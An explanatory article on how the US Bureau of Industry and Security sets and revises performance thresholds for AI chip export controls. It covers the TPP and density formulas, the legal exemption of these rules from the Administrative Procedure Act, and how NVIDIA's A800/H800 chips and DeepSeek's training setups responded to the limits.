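# How the US Executive Revises Performance Thresholds in Export Controls on AI Chips and Model Weights

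## What the controls cover and how a chip's performance is scored

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get the government's permission before sending certain processors to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Since October 2022, BIS has decided which chips need permission mainly by setting numerical limits on performance. It has revised those limits repeatedly, mostly through interim final rules, which take effect at once or within weeks and are opened to public comment only afterwards. BIS has also tried numerical limits on memory chips, on the computing power of whole data centers, and on model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work.

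### Licenses and the control list

Three US departments control exports. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that the State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions, and Commerce licenses "dual-use" goods, meaning commodities, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. AI chips are dual-use because the same processor can train a chatbot or a model that picks out military targets. Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiration date and lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) skip the usual public consultation. Under that authority, BIS maintains the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it amends whenever it changes a limit.

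An export license is BIS's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer for a particular use. Most goods leave the United States without one. Where the EAR require a license, the exporter applies, BIS consults other agencies (the Defense Department above all), and the government approves the sale, often with conditions, or refuses it. The license requirement also covers a "reexport", when someone sends the item from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer", when the item's user or use changes within a foreign country.

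To find out whether a product needs a license, an exporter looks it up on a control list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the most important one here is 3A090, which covers advanced chips. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components; software entries have a D instead, and technology entries an E. An entry describes the items it covers, gives the reason for control and the destinations that require a license, and lists any license exceptions, which are standing permissions that replace an application if the exporter meets their conditions. The controls also apply to chips inside other products. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips, and BIS has added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries to cover the remaining products that reach the same performance.

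Entry 3A090 uses numerical thresholds because an AI processor's design does not show whether it is meant for a weapons laboratory or a hospital's data center. Speed roughly separates chips that are useful for training large models from chips that are not, and an exporter can calculate it from a data sheet without guessing at anyone's intentions. However, two chips that differ in speed by one percent can have quite different legal status, and a manufacturer that knows the formula can design chips to stay just under the threshold.

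A chip below the limits may still fall under a neighboring entry, 3A991, which covers processors starting at a far lower level of performance. On its own, that entry requires a license for only a few destinations, and China is not among them. An exporter can therefore sell such a chip to a Chinese buyer without a license unless a separate rule restricts the buyer or the use.

### License requirement and license review policy

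The license requirement determines whether an exporter must apply for a license, and the license review policy is the standard BIS says it will use to decide the application. That standard can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application with no presumption either way.

The October 2023 rule, for example, combines the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) required a license to send advanced chips to a long list of countries that raise concerns about national security, missile proliferation or arms embargoes, leaving out some close partners. It would presume approval of license applications for most of these countries, but denial for Macau and Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, which for this purpose covers Hong Kong but not Macau, so the rules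 name Macau separately.

BIS can therefore loosen a control without changing the license requirement. In January 2026 it moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if they stayed under two performance limits and the applicant met other conditions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Exporters still had to apply for a license. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial still applied in most circumstances. News that the government has "allowed" a chip can therefore mean either that exporters no longer need a license or that BIS has eased its review of applications.

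The controls also consider who owns the buyer, because otherwise a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in a country where they can be shipped freely. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this requirement to November 17, 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, moved the requirement to a different part of the EAR. When BIS then announced that it would not enforce that rule, companies reasonably wondered whether the headquarters requirement still applied. It did, according to the BIS guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) summarized in June 2026.

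US rules also reach chips made abroad, through the EAR's foreign direct product rule. Broadly, a foreign-made chip that meets the performance limits falls under US control if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on equipment derived from them. Advanced chip factories depend heavily on such technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November 2026 while removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

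### Total processing performance

The main score is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the integrated circuit. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate takes three numbers and computes A × B + C, and neural networks consist very largely of this one step. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheets already include it, so in practice one takes the advertised figure, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or TFLOPS for floating-point numbers), and multiplies by the bit length.

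Bit length is the width of the numbers being multiplied, or the larger width if the inputs differ. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so under a limit on raw speed, whether a chip exceeded the limit could depend on which format the maker chose to advertise. Multiplying speed by bit length mostly removes that problem. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest score is used.

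TPP uses a chip's speed on dense matrices, not the higher speed that manufacturers often advertise. Many AI chips can run twice as fast when a matrix is "sparse", meaning that enough of its entries are zero in the right pattern, because they can skip some of the arithmetic.

The A100, a data-center processor that NVIDIA introduced in 2020, is a first example. Its data sheet lists 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits, or 624 with sparsity (NVIDIA, 2021). The dense 16-bit rate gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and the dense 8-bit rate of 624 TOPS gives the same score (624 × 8). Using the sparse figures would give 9,984 instead. The 64-bit rate of 19.5 TFLOPS gives only 1,248, which is disregarded because only the highest score counts.

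The chip's hardware specifications give the same figure. NVIDIA's engineering description (2020) lists 108 processing blocks, each doing 1,024 dense 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, for a total of 110,592 per cycle. At roughly 1.41 billion cycles per second, the chip does about 156 trillion per second, and 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100, the A100's successor, lists sparse rates, which must be halved to get the dense rates used to calculate TPP. For the SXM version, which mounts directly on a server board, it lists 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits and 1,979 at 16 bits. Halving the 8-bit rate gives 1,979 dense, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the TPP usually given for the H100. The engineer Glenn Lockwood lists the dense rates as 1,978.9 and 989.4, which lead to the same score within rounding. The version that plugs into a standard PCIe slot is slower, with an 8-bit rate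 of 3,026 sparse or 1,513 dense, and has a TPP of 12,104.

### Performance density

The second score relates computing power to the size of the silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area.

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimeters, includes the area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors. Advanced factories build these transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. Memory stacks beside the processor are not logic dies, so they do not count.

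NVIDIA gives the A100's die area as 826 square millimeters, so the chip's performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. The H100's die area is 814 square millimeters, according to *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from the cloud company Spheron, so its performance density is about 19.45.

| Chip | Dense rate at 8 bits (trillions per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
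| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 |
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 |
| H100 PCIe | 1,513 | 12,104 | 814 | 14.87 |

Under the October 2023 limits, the stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

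The H100 far exceeds every threshold. The A100 exceeds them only slightly, by 4 percent on TPP and 2 percent on density. An A100 slowed from 312 to 299 TFLOPS would have a TPP of 4,784 and a density of 5.79, which would put it in the paragraph with lighter controls. For chips in that paragraph, the 2023 rule included a license exception that let an exporter notify BIS and wait out a 25-day review instead of applying for a license.

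Density matters because buyers can make up for less powerful chips by using more of them. If an A100 were cut in half, each half would score 2,496, under the 4,800 threshold, and two of them would do the work of the original. But halving the chip also halves its area, so the density stays at 6.04 and 3A090.a still applies. Spreading the same circuits over more silicon lowers the density but is expensive. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need more than 2,500 square millimeters, about the area of three A100 dies, to get its density under 1.6. A small enough chip does avoid the controls. A quarter of an A100 would score 1,248, and below 1,600 the entry does not apply at any density.

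Both scores describe a theoretical peak and leave out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. NVIDIA sold the A100 with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and the larger version's memory was also faster. The two versions have the same TPP, but NVIDIA measured the 80-gigabyte version as up to 1.25 times as fast on one speech-recognition test. Lockwood describes the H200 as an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP of 15,832, although it is plainly better for work limited by memory.

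Because TPP weights operations by bit length, it appears to understate the improvement from the A100 to the H100. The H100's TPP is 3.2 times the A100's. But a developer whose model tolerates 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100's processing units do not support, can go from 312 trillion operations per second to 1,979 trillion, more than six times as many. NVIDIA advertises training up to nine times as fast on large language models, though that is a vendor's best case and partly reflects other improvements.

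### The revisions in order

The dates given below for rules are when they were published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Rules can be released or take effect on other dates. BIS released the first rule on October 7, 2022, six days before publication. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before publication, but the GAO, Congress's audit office, records that companies did not have to comply with it until May 15 at the earliest. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule.

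| Date | Instrument | Quantity limited | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 13, 2022 | Interim final rule creating 3A090 | Chip's arithmetic rate and data transfer rate | Tighter |
| October 25, 2023 | Interim final rule | TPP and performance density | Tighter |
| April 4, 2024 | Interim final rule with corrections | None | Neither |
| December 5, 2024 | Interim final rule | Bandwidth density of high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
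| January 15, 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (interim final) | Total TPP shipped; computation used to train a model | Tighter, never enforced |
| January 16, 2025 | Interim final rule on chip factories | Transistor count | Tighter |
| April 9, 2025 | Letter to NVIDIA on the H20 chip | Memory and interconnect bandwidth | Tighter |
| May 13, 2025 | Announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule | The limits of January 15, 2025 | Looser |
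| January 15, 2026 | Final rule on license review policy | TPP and total memory bandwidth | Looser |
| November 19, 2026 | Interim final rule on remote access | Total TPP that a data center provides to certain customers | Tighter |
| November 19, 2026 | Same rule, removing the model-weight entry | Computation used to train a model | Looser |

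## The law that lets BIS change a threshold overnight

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Fergusson and colleagues count ECRA among the statutes that delegate part of that power to the executive branch. BIS can rewrite a chip threshold in a day because Congress gave it almost no guidance on what the threshold should be and exempted it from the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them.

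Lawyers cite ECRA by its section numbers in either the 2018 act or Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes.

| ECRA section | Title 50 section | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1752 | 4811 | Policy aims |
| 1753 | 4812 | The President's power to control exports |
| 1754 | 4813 | The Commerce Secretary's powers |
| 1758 | 4817 | Emerging and foundational technologies |
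| 1762 | 4821 | Exemption from the APA; notice to Congress |

### A broad power without numbers

Section 1753 requires the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. The controls must serve the aims in section 1752, which include preserving US military superiority, strengthening the defense industrial base and carrying out foreign policy. The ten paragraphs of aims in the U.S. Code don't specify a processing speed or memory bandwidth, or a method for choosing one. The closest thing to a standard is that controls should focus on "core technologies" that could pose a serious threat to national security.

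Several of the aims also conflict. Congress wanted the United States to keep its lead in science and manufacturing, and it required officials to continually evaluate how export controls affect that lead. It warned that controls the United States imposes alone work less well on goods that are widely available abroad. Yet officials may use the authority only to further all of these objectives. An official could cite section 1752 to support a TPP limit of either 4,800 or 6,000.

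Congress expected the controls to change. Section 1752 calls for an efficient process to update them regularly, and for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely" and flexible enough to meet new threats. BIS might defend an overnight change as timely even if a company that lost a market because of it objects that it wasn't predictable.

Section 1754(a), as codified in the U.S. Code, lists sixteen powers that the Commerce Secretary exercises in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The chip thresholds depend mainly on the power to keep a list of controlled items and the power to require licenses. Another paragraph covers license exceptions. Paragraph 15 lets BIS inform companies of a license requirement by amending a regulation or by giving "specific notice" to an individual company. This is the statutory basis for the "is informed" letter, a notice that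 a named product, destination or use now needs a license. Paragraph 16 covers any other action that is necessary to carry out ECRA and that no other law prohibits.

Paragraph 6 comes closest to constraining the thresholds. It requires a process for assessing whether enough of a comparable foreign product is available to make a US control ineffective, and some mechanism to address the problem. But it does not require BIS to raise a threshold when foreign chips catch up.

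BIS does not usually cite a particular paragraph of the statute as its authority for a threshold. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), which eased review for some chips bound for China, BIS cited section 1753 and all sixteen powers together.

### The exemption in section 1762

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) has governed federal agencies since 1946. An agency that wants to change a rule normally publishes a proposal, considers public comments, and publishes the final rule with an explanation at least 30 days before it takes effect. A company that the rule harms can then ask a federal court to strike it down, for example because the agency's reasoning was arbitrary.

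Section 1762(a) of ECRA exempts BIS's export control work from the usual rulemaking procedure and from court review under Title 5. As printed in the U.S. Code, it exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of that title. Section 553 contains the notice-and-comment procedure and the 30-day delay before a rule takes effect. The sections after it mostly concern hearings and licenses, and sections 701 to 706 provide for court review. Congress made two exceptions, neither of which concerns the control list. The exemption doesn't cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so that law still applies to BIS.

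Other agencies can skip public comment if they have "good cause", but they have to explain the cause, and a court can reject the explanation. BIS can skip comment without an emergency or an explanation. When it does invite comments, the APA does not require it to answer them. BIS also does not have to analyze effects on small businesses, because the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires that analysis only when the law requires a proposed rule. BIS prepared no such analysis for its October 2022, October 2023 or January 2026 rules.

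Parts of the first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect on October 7, 2022, the day BIS released it. The provision extending US control to foreign-made advanced chips followed on October 21. BIS took comments while the rule was in force and later extended the comment deadline to January 31, 2023. The Federal Register lists 49 comments on that rule and 41 on its October 2023 successor.

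BIS wrote its own transition terms. Under the 2022 rule, goods already on the dock or in transit on October 7 could proceed without a new license if they left before November 7. A temporary general license, valid until April 7, 2023, let companies not headquartered in China or certain other countries keep using Chinese plants to assemble and test controlled chips for customers outside China. BIS asked for comments on whether to extend the license, but kept the decision for itself and the agencies it consulted.

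### Why the foreign-affairs exemption is different

Section 1762(a) is broader than the APA's own exemption for rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", at 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(1), which people often cite to explain BIS's freedom. The APA exemption lifts only the requirements of section 553, so a company can still sue under sections 701 to 706 and argue that the rule is arbitrary. It also depends on what the rule is about, which a challenger can dispute. A chip maker could argue, for instance, that a limit on a commercial processor is ordinary economic regulation. Section 1762(a) depends only on whether BIS is exercising a function under ECRA.

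BIS has cited the two exemptions in different combinations. In October 2022 it relied on section 1762 and added that the rule was "independently exempt" under the foreign-affairs provision. The October 2023 rule cited both exemptions in the same words. BIS cited section 1762 alone in January 2026 and again in November 2026, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which delayed a rule on affiliates of restricted companies until January 10, 2027. Citing section 1762 alone is sufficient because a rule needs only one valid exemption. For the same reason, section 1762(a) also covers the 2024 and 2025 rules that BIS issued under ECRA, whatever else their preambles cite.

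If the other exemption BIS cited in 2022 and 2023 also applied, then BIS could have skipped prior comment without section 1762, and section 1762 mainly added protection from lawsuits. Without that protection, a court hearing an APA case could ask why BIS chose 4,800 rather than another number, and could send the rule back if the answer was poor.

### What Congress used to expect

This exemption predates the 2018 law. Section 13(a) of the Export Administration Act of 1979 excluded Commerce's export functions from the same sections of the APA that ECRA lists, in nearly the same words. Cordell's *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a paper from the end of the Cold War, traces part of the reasoning to the Export Control Act of 1949, which was that the President could act quickly abroad and courts lacked expertise in foreign policy.

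But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) shows that section 13(b) of the 1979 Act also stated Congress's intent that, "to the extent practicable", Commerce should propose all regulations imposing export controls and give the public a meaningful opportunity to comment before they took effect. If Commerce made a control effective immediately, it was to take comments afterwards, consider them fully, and reissue the regulation in final form.

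These were statements of intent with a broad qualification, and because APA review was unavailable, an exporter would have had little means of enforcing them. Still, they made prior comment the default. The 1979 Act lapsed in 2001, after which presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers, and Congress repealed the Act when it passed ECRA. Section 1762 of ECRA keeps the exemption but replaces the comment language with a duty to notify two congressional committees.

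BIS's practice since 2022 only partly matches the old fallback in section 13(b). BIS took comments on the October 2022 rule after issuing it, as section 13(b) provided for, but when it revised the limits a year later, it issued another interim final rule. The January 2026 rule was final from the start and set no comment period. Section 13(b) might not have applied to the January rule, because it covered regulations "imposing controls" and that rule relaxed one.

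### The comment requirement that BIS did not have to meet

ECRA does require public comment in one place. Section 1758 orders the President to set up a continuing interagency process to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The process must draw on public and classified information, consider how controls would affect the technologies' development at home and abroad, and "include a notice and comment period". Commerce must then control these technologies, at least by requiring a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

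The section came out of a debate about investment. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* explains that bills introduced in 2017 would have let the government's foreign-investment committee review US companies' deals abroad that might release sensitive technology. Congress addressed the problem through export controls instead, using what the law firm's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) calls a "regular order" process. The process moved slowly. BIS first asked for comments on emerging technologies in November 2018, and it was still asking the public how to define "foundational" ones in August 2020.

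BIS controlled AI chips through its general powers under sections 1753 and 1754 rather than through section 1758, which requires public comment. Nothing in section 1758 makes it the only route to a new control. It also excludes technologies that the foreign-investment statute already classes as "critical", including items on the control list for reasons of regional stability. BIS gives regional stability as one of its reasons for controlling advanced chips, and once it lists a chip for that reason, the chip falls outside section 1758.

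Calling this evasion would be a stretch. Section 1758 mainly concerns technological know-how, and it does not oblige Commerce to require a license when a company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers, which describes most chip sales. Even under section 1758, Commerce may impose interim controls, for example by informing a company that it needs a license. But the choice of route still helped BIS legally, because a company could cite the comment requirement in section 1758 as a specific command from Congress, and sections 1753 and 1754 contain no similar requirement.

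### Checks inside the government

Section 1762(c) requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before any proposed amendment to the EAR, and to explain its intent and rationale. Congress set no minimum notice period, so notice the day before would seem to satisfy the text. Elsewhere in ECRA, Congress required at least 30 days' notice to the committees before Commerce licenses certain exports to countries that support terrorism. Section 1762(c) does not let the committees delay or block an amendment. As written, it also does not cover a letter to a single company, because such a letter does not amend the EAR. Congress has considered bills that would change the delegation, but section 1762 still had its original wording in March 2026.

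Other agencies have more influence over the content of a rule. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ECRA does not list the Treasury among the departments that the Commerce Secretary must consult, although it allows for other agencies "as appropriate". The decision to change a threshold may therefore come from outside BIS, even though BIS signs the rule.

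Under Executive Order 12866, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews "significant" rules before publication. BIS declared the October 2022 rule not significant because it pertained to a military or foreign affairs function, but the January 2026 rule counted as significant.

A rule may not make it through this review. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent the office a final rule on February 26, 2026, and that the office announced its withdrawal on March 13. According to an earlier regulatory agenda, the rule was meant to replace parts of the AI Diffusion Rule with something simpler. Eight months later, BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's provisions in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The public had no part in the February draft, and the delay came from within the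 executive branch.

Congress can also cancel a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. Cancelling a rule takes a joint resolution that the President signs or that Congress passes over a veto. The act begins at section 801 of Title 5, so it is not among the sections that ECRA makes inapplicable. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that the GAO applied the act to Commerce's announcement of May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The GAO concluded that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the act, but that the planned rescission was not yet ready for review. Commerce had not submitted the announcement to Congress.

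### What a court can still decide

Without APA review, an exporter can challenge BIS only by claiming that it violated the Constitution or acted "ultra vires", meaning beyond the power Congress gave it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided two ultra vires cases under ECRA in July 2022. Neither concerned chips, but together they show how hard it would be to challenge a threshold.

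In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (D.C. Cir. 2022), FedEx challenged Commerce's practice of penalizing carriers that unknowingly help break export rules. FedEx argued that Congress had removed only APA review, so the court should interpret the statute in the ordinary way. The court refused, reasoning that this would restore the lawsuit Congress had taken away. Borrowing from an earlier case, it compared the remaining type of claim to a Hail Mary pass. A challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. Ordinary mistakes of law or fact are not enough.

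In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit applied this test to the breadth of section 1754. Commerce had accused Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, of using forced labor and put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that generally may not receive US exports. Changji denied the accusation. It also argued that section 1754(a)(2) provides for a list of foreign parties that threaten the United States through weapons, terrorism, military programs or attacks on infrastructure, and does not mention human rights.

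The court held at the preliminary stage that Changji's argument was unlikely to succeed. Human rights appear elsewhere among ECRA's foreign-policy aims, and paragraph 16 lets Commerce take other action needed to carry out the act. The paragraph about the list neither authorized nor forbade listing human-rights abusers. The judges added that they owe the executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security.

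This makes it hard for a chip maker to challenge a threshold. ECRA sets no numerical limit that a BIS threshold could contradict. A company that thinks 4,800 is too low, or that performance density is a poor measure of a chip's military value, is alleging an ordinary error, which the D.C. Circuit will not review. Section 1752's restriction to actions that further "all of the objectives" looks more promising because it is mandatory, but it is far too vague to show clearly whether any threshold is lawful. A complete failure to notify the two committees would be a clearer violation. The court also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an ultra vires claim, so a license applicant would struggle to enforce even BIS's own published review policy.

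Exporters have occasionally won in court. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), a Commerce official had reversed a decision clearing an equipment exporter, then imposed a $150,000 fine and a 15-year ban on exporting. The 1979 Act allowed the official only to "affirm, modify, or vacate" such a decision, and the D.C. Circuit held that reversing it was unlawful. Cordell points out that even exporters who win get limited relief, because the case goes back to the agency, which can reach the same result lawfully.

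In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, considers this a particular concern for agencies like BIS that rely on broad terms such as "national security". The risk to the chip thresholds seems smaller, because *Loper Bright* interpreted section 706 of the APA, from which section 1762(a) exempts BIS, and the D.C. Circuit had already described ultra vires review as harder on challengers than *Chevron* was. The decision may still influence how judges view broad delegations.

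Constitutional claims are difficult because, as Cordell notes, there is no general constitutional right to trade abroad. Cordell expects such claims to arise mostly when the government penalizes a particular exporter. FedEx argued that its penalties violated due process, but the trial court asked only whether the policy had a rational basis and rejected the claim. FedEx did not appeal that part of the decision.

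### The arguments over the exemption

The best practical argument for the exemption is that advance notice would allow stockpiling. If BIS proposed to lower a TPP limit, took comments for 60 days and needed several more months to answer them, Chinese buyers would know which chips were about to require a license. Until the rule took effect, they could legally buy as many as suppliers could deliver. If the limit instead took effect immediately, as the 2022 rule did, only goods already in transit could still be delivered without a license.

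BIS has not always used this advantage. The October 2023 rule took effect 30 days after it went on public display, which is about the delay the APA normally requires between publication and effect. The exemption still spared BIS the additional months that a proposal would have taken, but BIS voluntarily gave buyers roughly a month to act, which could be enough to defeat the control.

The stockpiling argument also doesn't apply when BIS loosens a rule, because buyers have no reason to rush to buy chips that are about to become easier to get. Yet the January 2026 relaxation took effect on the day of publication, without any opportunity for comment. A defender could fairly answer that loosening a control may be part of a negotiation with another government, and that a public proposal would reveal the US position. But that is an argument for using the APA's foreign-affairs exemption, which would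 permit the same speed and still allow challenges in court.

Secrecy is a second reason for letting BIS change thresholds without public comment. A threshold may depend on intelligence about what foreign laboratories can build, and BIS may have to reveal that intelligence if it must justify the number publicly. Yet in section 1758 Congress required a process that uses classified information and also takes public comments. BIS could publish a proposed limit and the engineering case for it while withholding the intelligence. Commenters would see only part of the evidence, but they could still point out that a formula misclassifies a product.

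Those who want more procedure argue that BIS should hear from companies before a rule takes effect, because chip designers can tell whether a definition is ambiguous or covers a product that BIS did not have in mind. BIS can reply that it hears from the same companies afterwards, and that ECRA provides for technical advisory committees. But by the time companies comment on a rule already in effect, sellers may have canceled orders or redesigned products around the mistake.

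Cordell had earlier argued for restoring court review, saying it would keep Commerce faithful to the statute and protect exporters from needless losses. Cordell rejected the objection that lawsuits would flood in, arguing that the prospect of review would make officials write clearer rules, that existing doctrines limit who can sue and when, and that litigation is expensive enough to discourage frivolous cases. Cordell also addressed the harder objection, that judges should not second-guess national security, by arguing that other export-control statutes allow review without crippling the executive and that courts could decide legal questions while leaving policy alone.

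Under that approach, a court could decide whether a product falls under an entry on the control list, but it would probably still defer to BIS on where to set the limit. Judicial review would therefore affect the thresholds less than either side tends to assume. It would also cause little delay, since a lawsuit normally begins after a rule has taken effect and the rule stays in force unless a judge suspends it. The need to move quickly can justify issuing a rule without proposing it first, but it does not explain why Congress also barred ordinary court challenges.

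## The first chip thresholds and their rewriting, 2022 to 2023

BIS's first limits on AI chips applied only to chips that had both high computing speed and fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA slowed the connections and left the computing speed unchanged, which let it keep selling to China without a license for about a year. BIS then rewrote the limits, and NVIDIA designed another chip that scored just below the new limits.

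### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created entry 3A090 with two conditions, and a chip needed a license for China only if it met both:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second (GB/s) with other chips.
- It had a processing score, an earlier version of TPP, of at least 4,800.

The 600 GB/s threshold applied to a chip's total transfer rate over all its inputs and outputs, in both directions. BIS excluded traffic to and from volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A chip with very fast memory but slow links to other processors was therefore outside the entry. BIS also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid the control by lowering the rate with a software setting that the buyer could undo.

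Link speed matters because developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of chips at once. Each chip works on part of the model or part of the data, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. If the links are slow, the chips spend time waiting. Fortune (2023) attributed the condition to this, since chips with fast links are especially suited to networking in data centers and supercomputers. The condition also exempted fast processors that mostly work alone, such as graphics cards in home computers.

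Thea Kendler, the BIS official who presented the rule to industry, said that BIS had written it to cover only the most advanced chips and supercomputers of the time. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) gives the computing limit more simply as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. NVIDIA's A100 only just exceeds that limit, and its links to other chips run at exactly the rule's other limit, 600 GB/s, so BIS appears to have based both limits on the A100.

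Kendler also said that the United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage in technologies such as advanced chips, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". A fixed limit can serve that aim, because chips elsewhere keep improving while buyers in China stay at the 2022 level. But the October 2022 limits capped processing scores only for chips with fast links, so a chip with slow enough links could have any processing score.

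### The A800 and H800

NVIDIA's A800 was an A100 with slower links. According to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, it went into production in the third quarter of 2022, and a Chinese distributor's website listed its transfer rate as 400 GB/s, compared with the A100's 600. At least two large Chinese server makers were soon offering it, one of them in a product previously advertised with the A100. TechPowerUp described the link speed as the only difference between the two chips. So the A800 kept the A100's processing score of 4,992, which was above the limit, but didn't meet the transfer-rate condition.

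NVIDIA could move quickly because slowing the links does not require a new processor design. It also had a commercial reason to hurry. According to Fortune, NVIDIA disclosed in August 2022, after the government first restricted its sales, that about $400 million in expected quarterly sales to China was at risk.

The H800, the Chinese version of the H100, followed in 2023. Data Center Dynamics reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it and that NVIDIA would not disclose exactly how it differed from the H100. Published figures for its link speed disagree, apparently because there were two versions. TechPowerUp reports that NVIDIA cut the speed from 600 to 300 GB/s on the version for standard PCIe slots. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cut from 900 to 400 GB/s on the faster SXM version.

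Zhao and colleagues, of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, mention only one other reduction, in the speed of 64-bit arithmetic. This cut doesn't affect the processing score, which comes from the chip's faster low-precision arithmetic. It probably relates to a separate control in the October 2022 rule, on supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer partly by its 64-bit speed, with a threshold of 100 quadrillion operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s would reach that speed.

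If the H800 otherwise matched the H100, its processing score was 15,832, more than three times the limit. A Chinese company could still buy it without a license under 3A090, while the much slower A100 remained restricted.

### What DeepSeek reported about training on H800s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published an unusually detailed account of the work, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The report gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Only some are active because V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token to only a few of the many small subnetworks, called experts, in its layers.

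This saves arithmetic but requires a lot of communication. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so a token's data had to travel to the chips that held its experts and then back. Communication would have taken about as long as computation if the two had run one after the other.

DeepSeek's engineers limited the effect of the slow links. They avoided tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic of a single layer among chips and needs very fast links between them. They put eight network adapters in each server to make up for some of the lost speed. They also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the slower network between servers only once per server, and the links inside that server then carried it to the right chips.

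DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that chips could compute on one batch of data while exchanging another. The technical report describes this overlap as nearly complete. But DeepSeek had to set aside 20 of each chip's processing blocks to manage communication, and those blocks could not do the model's arithmetic at the same time.

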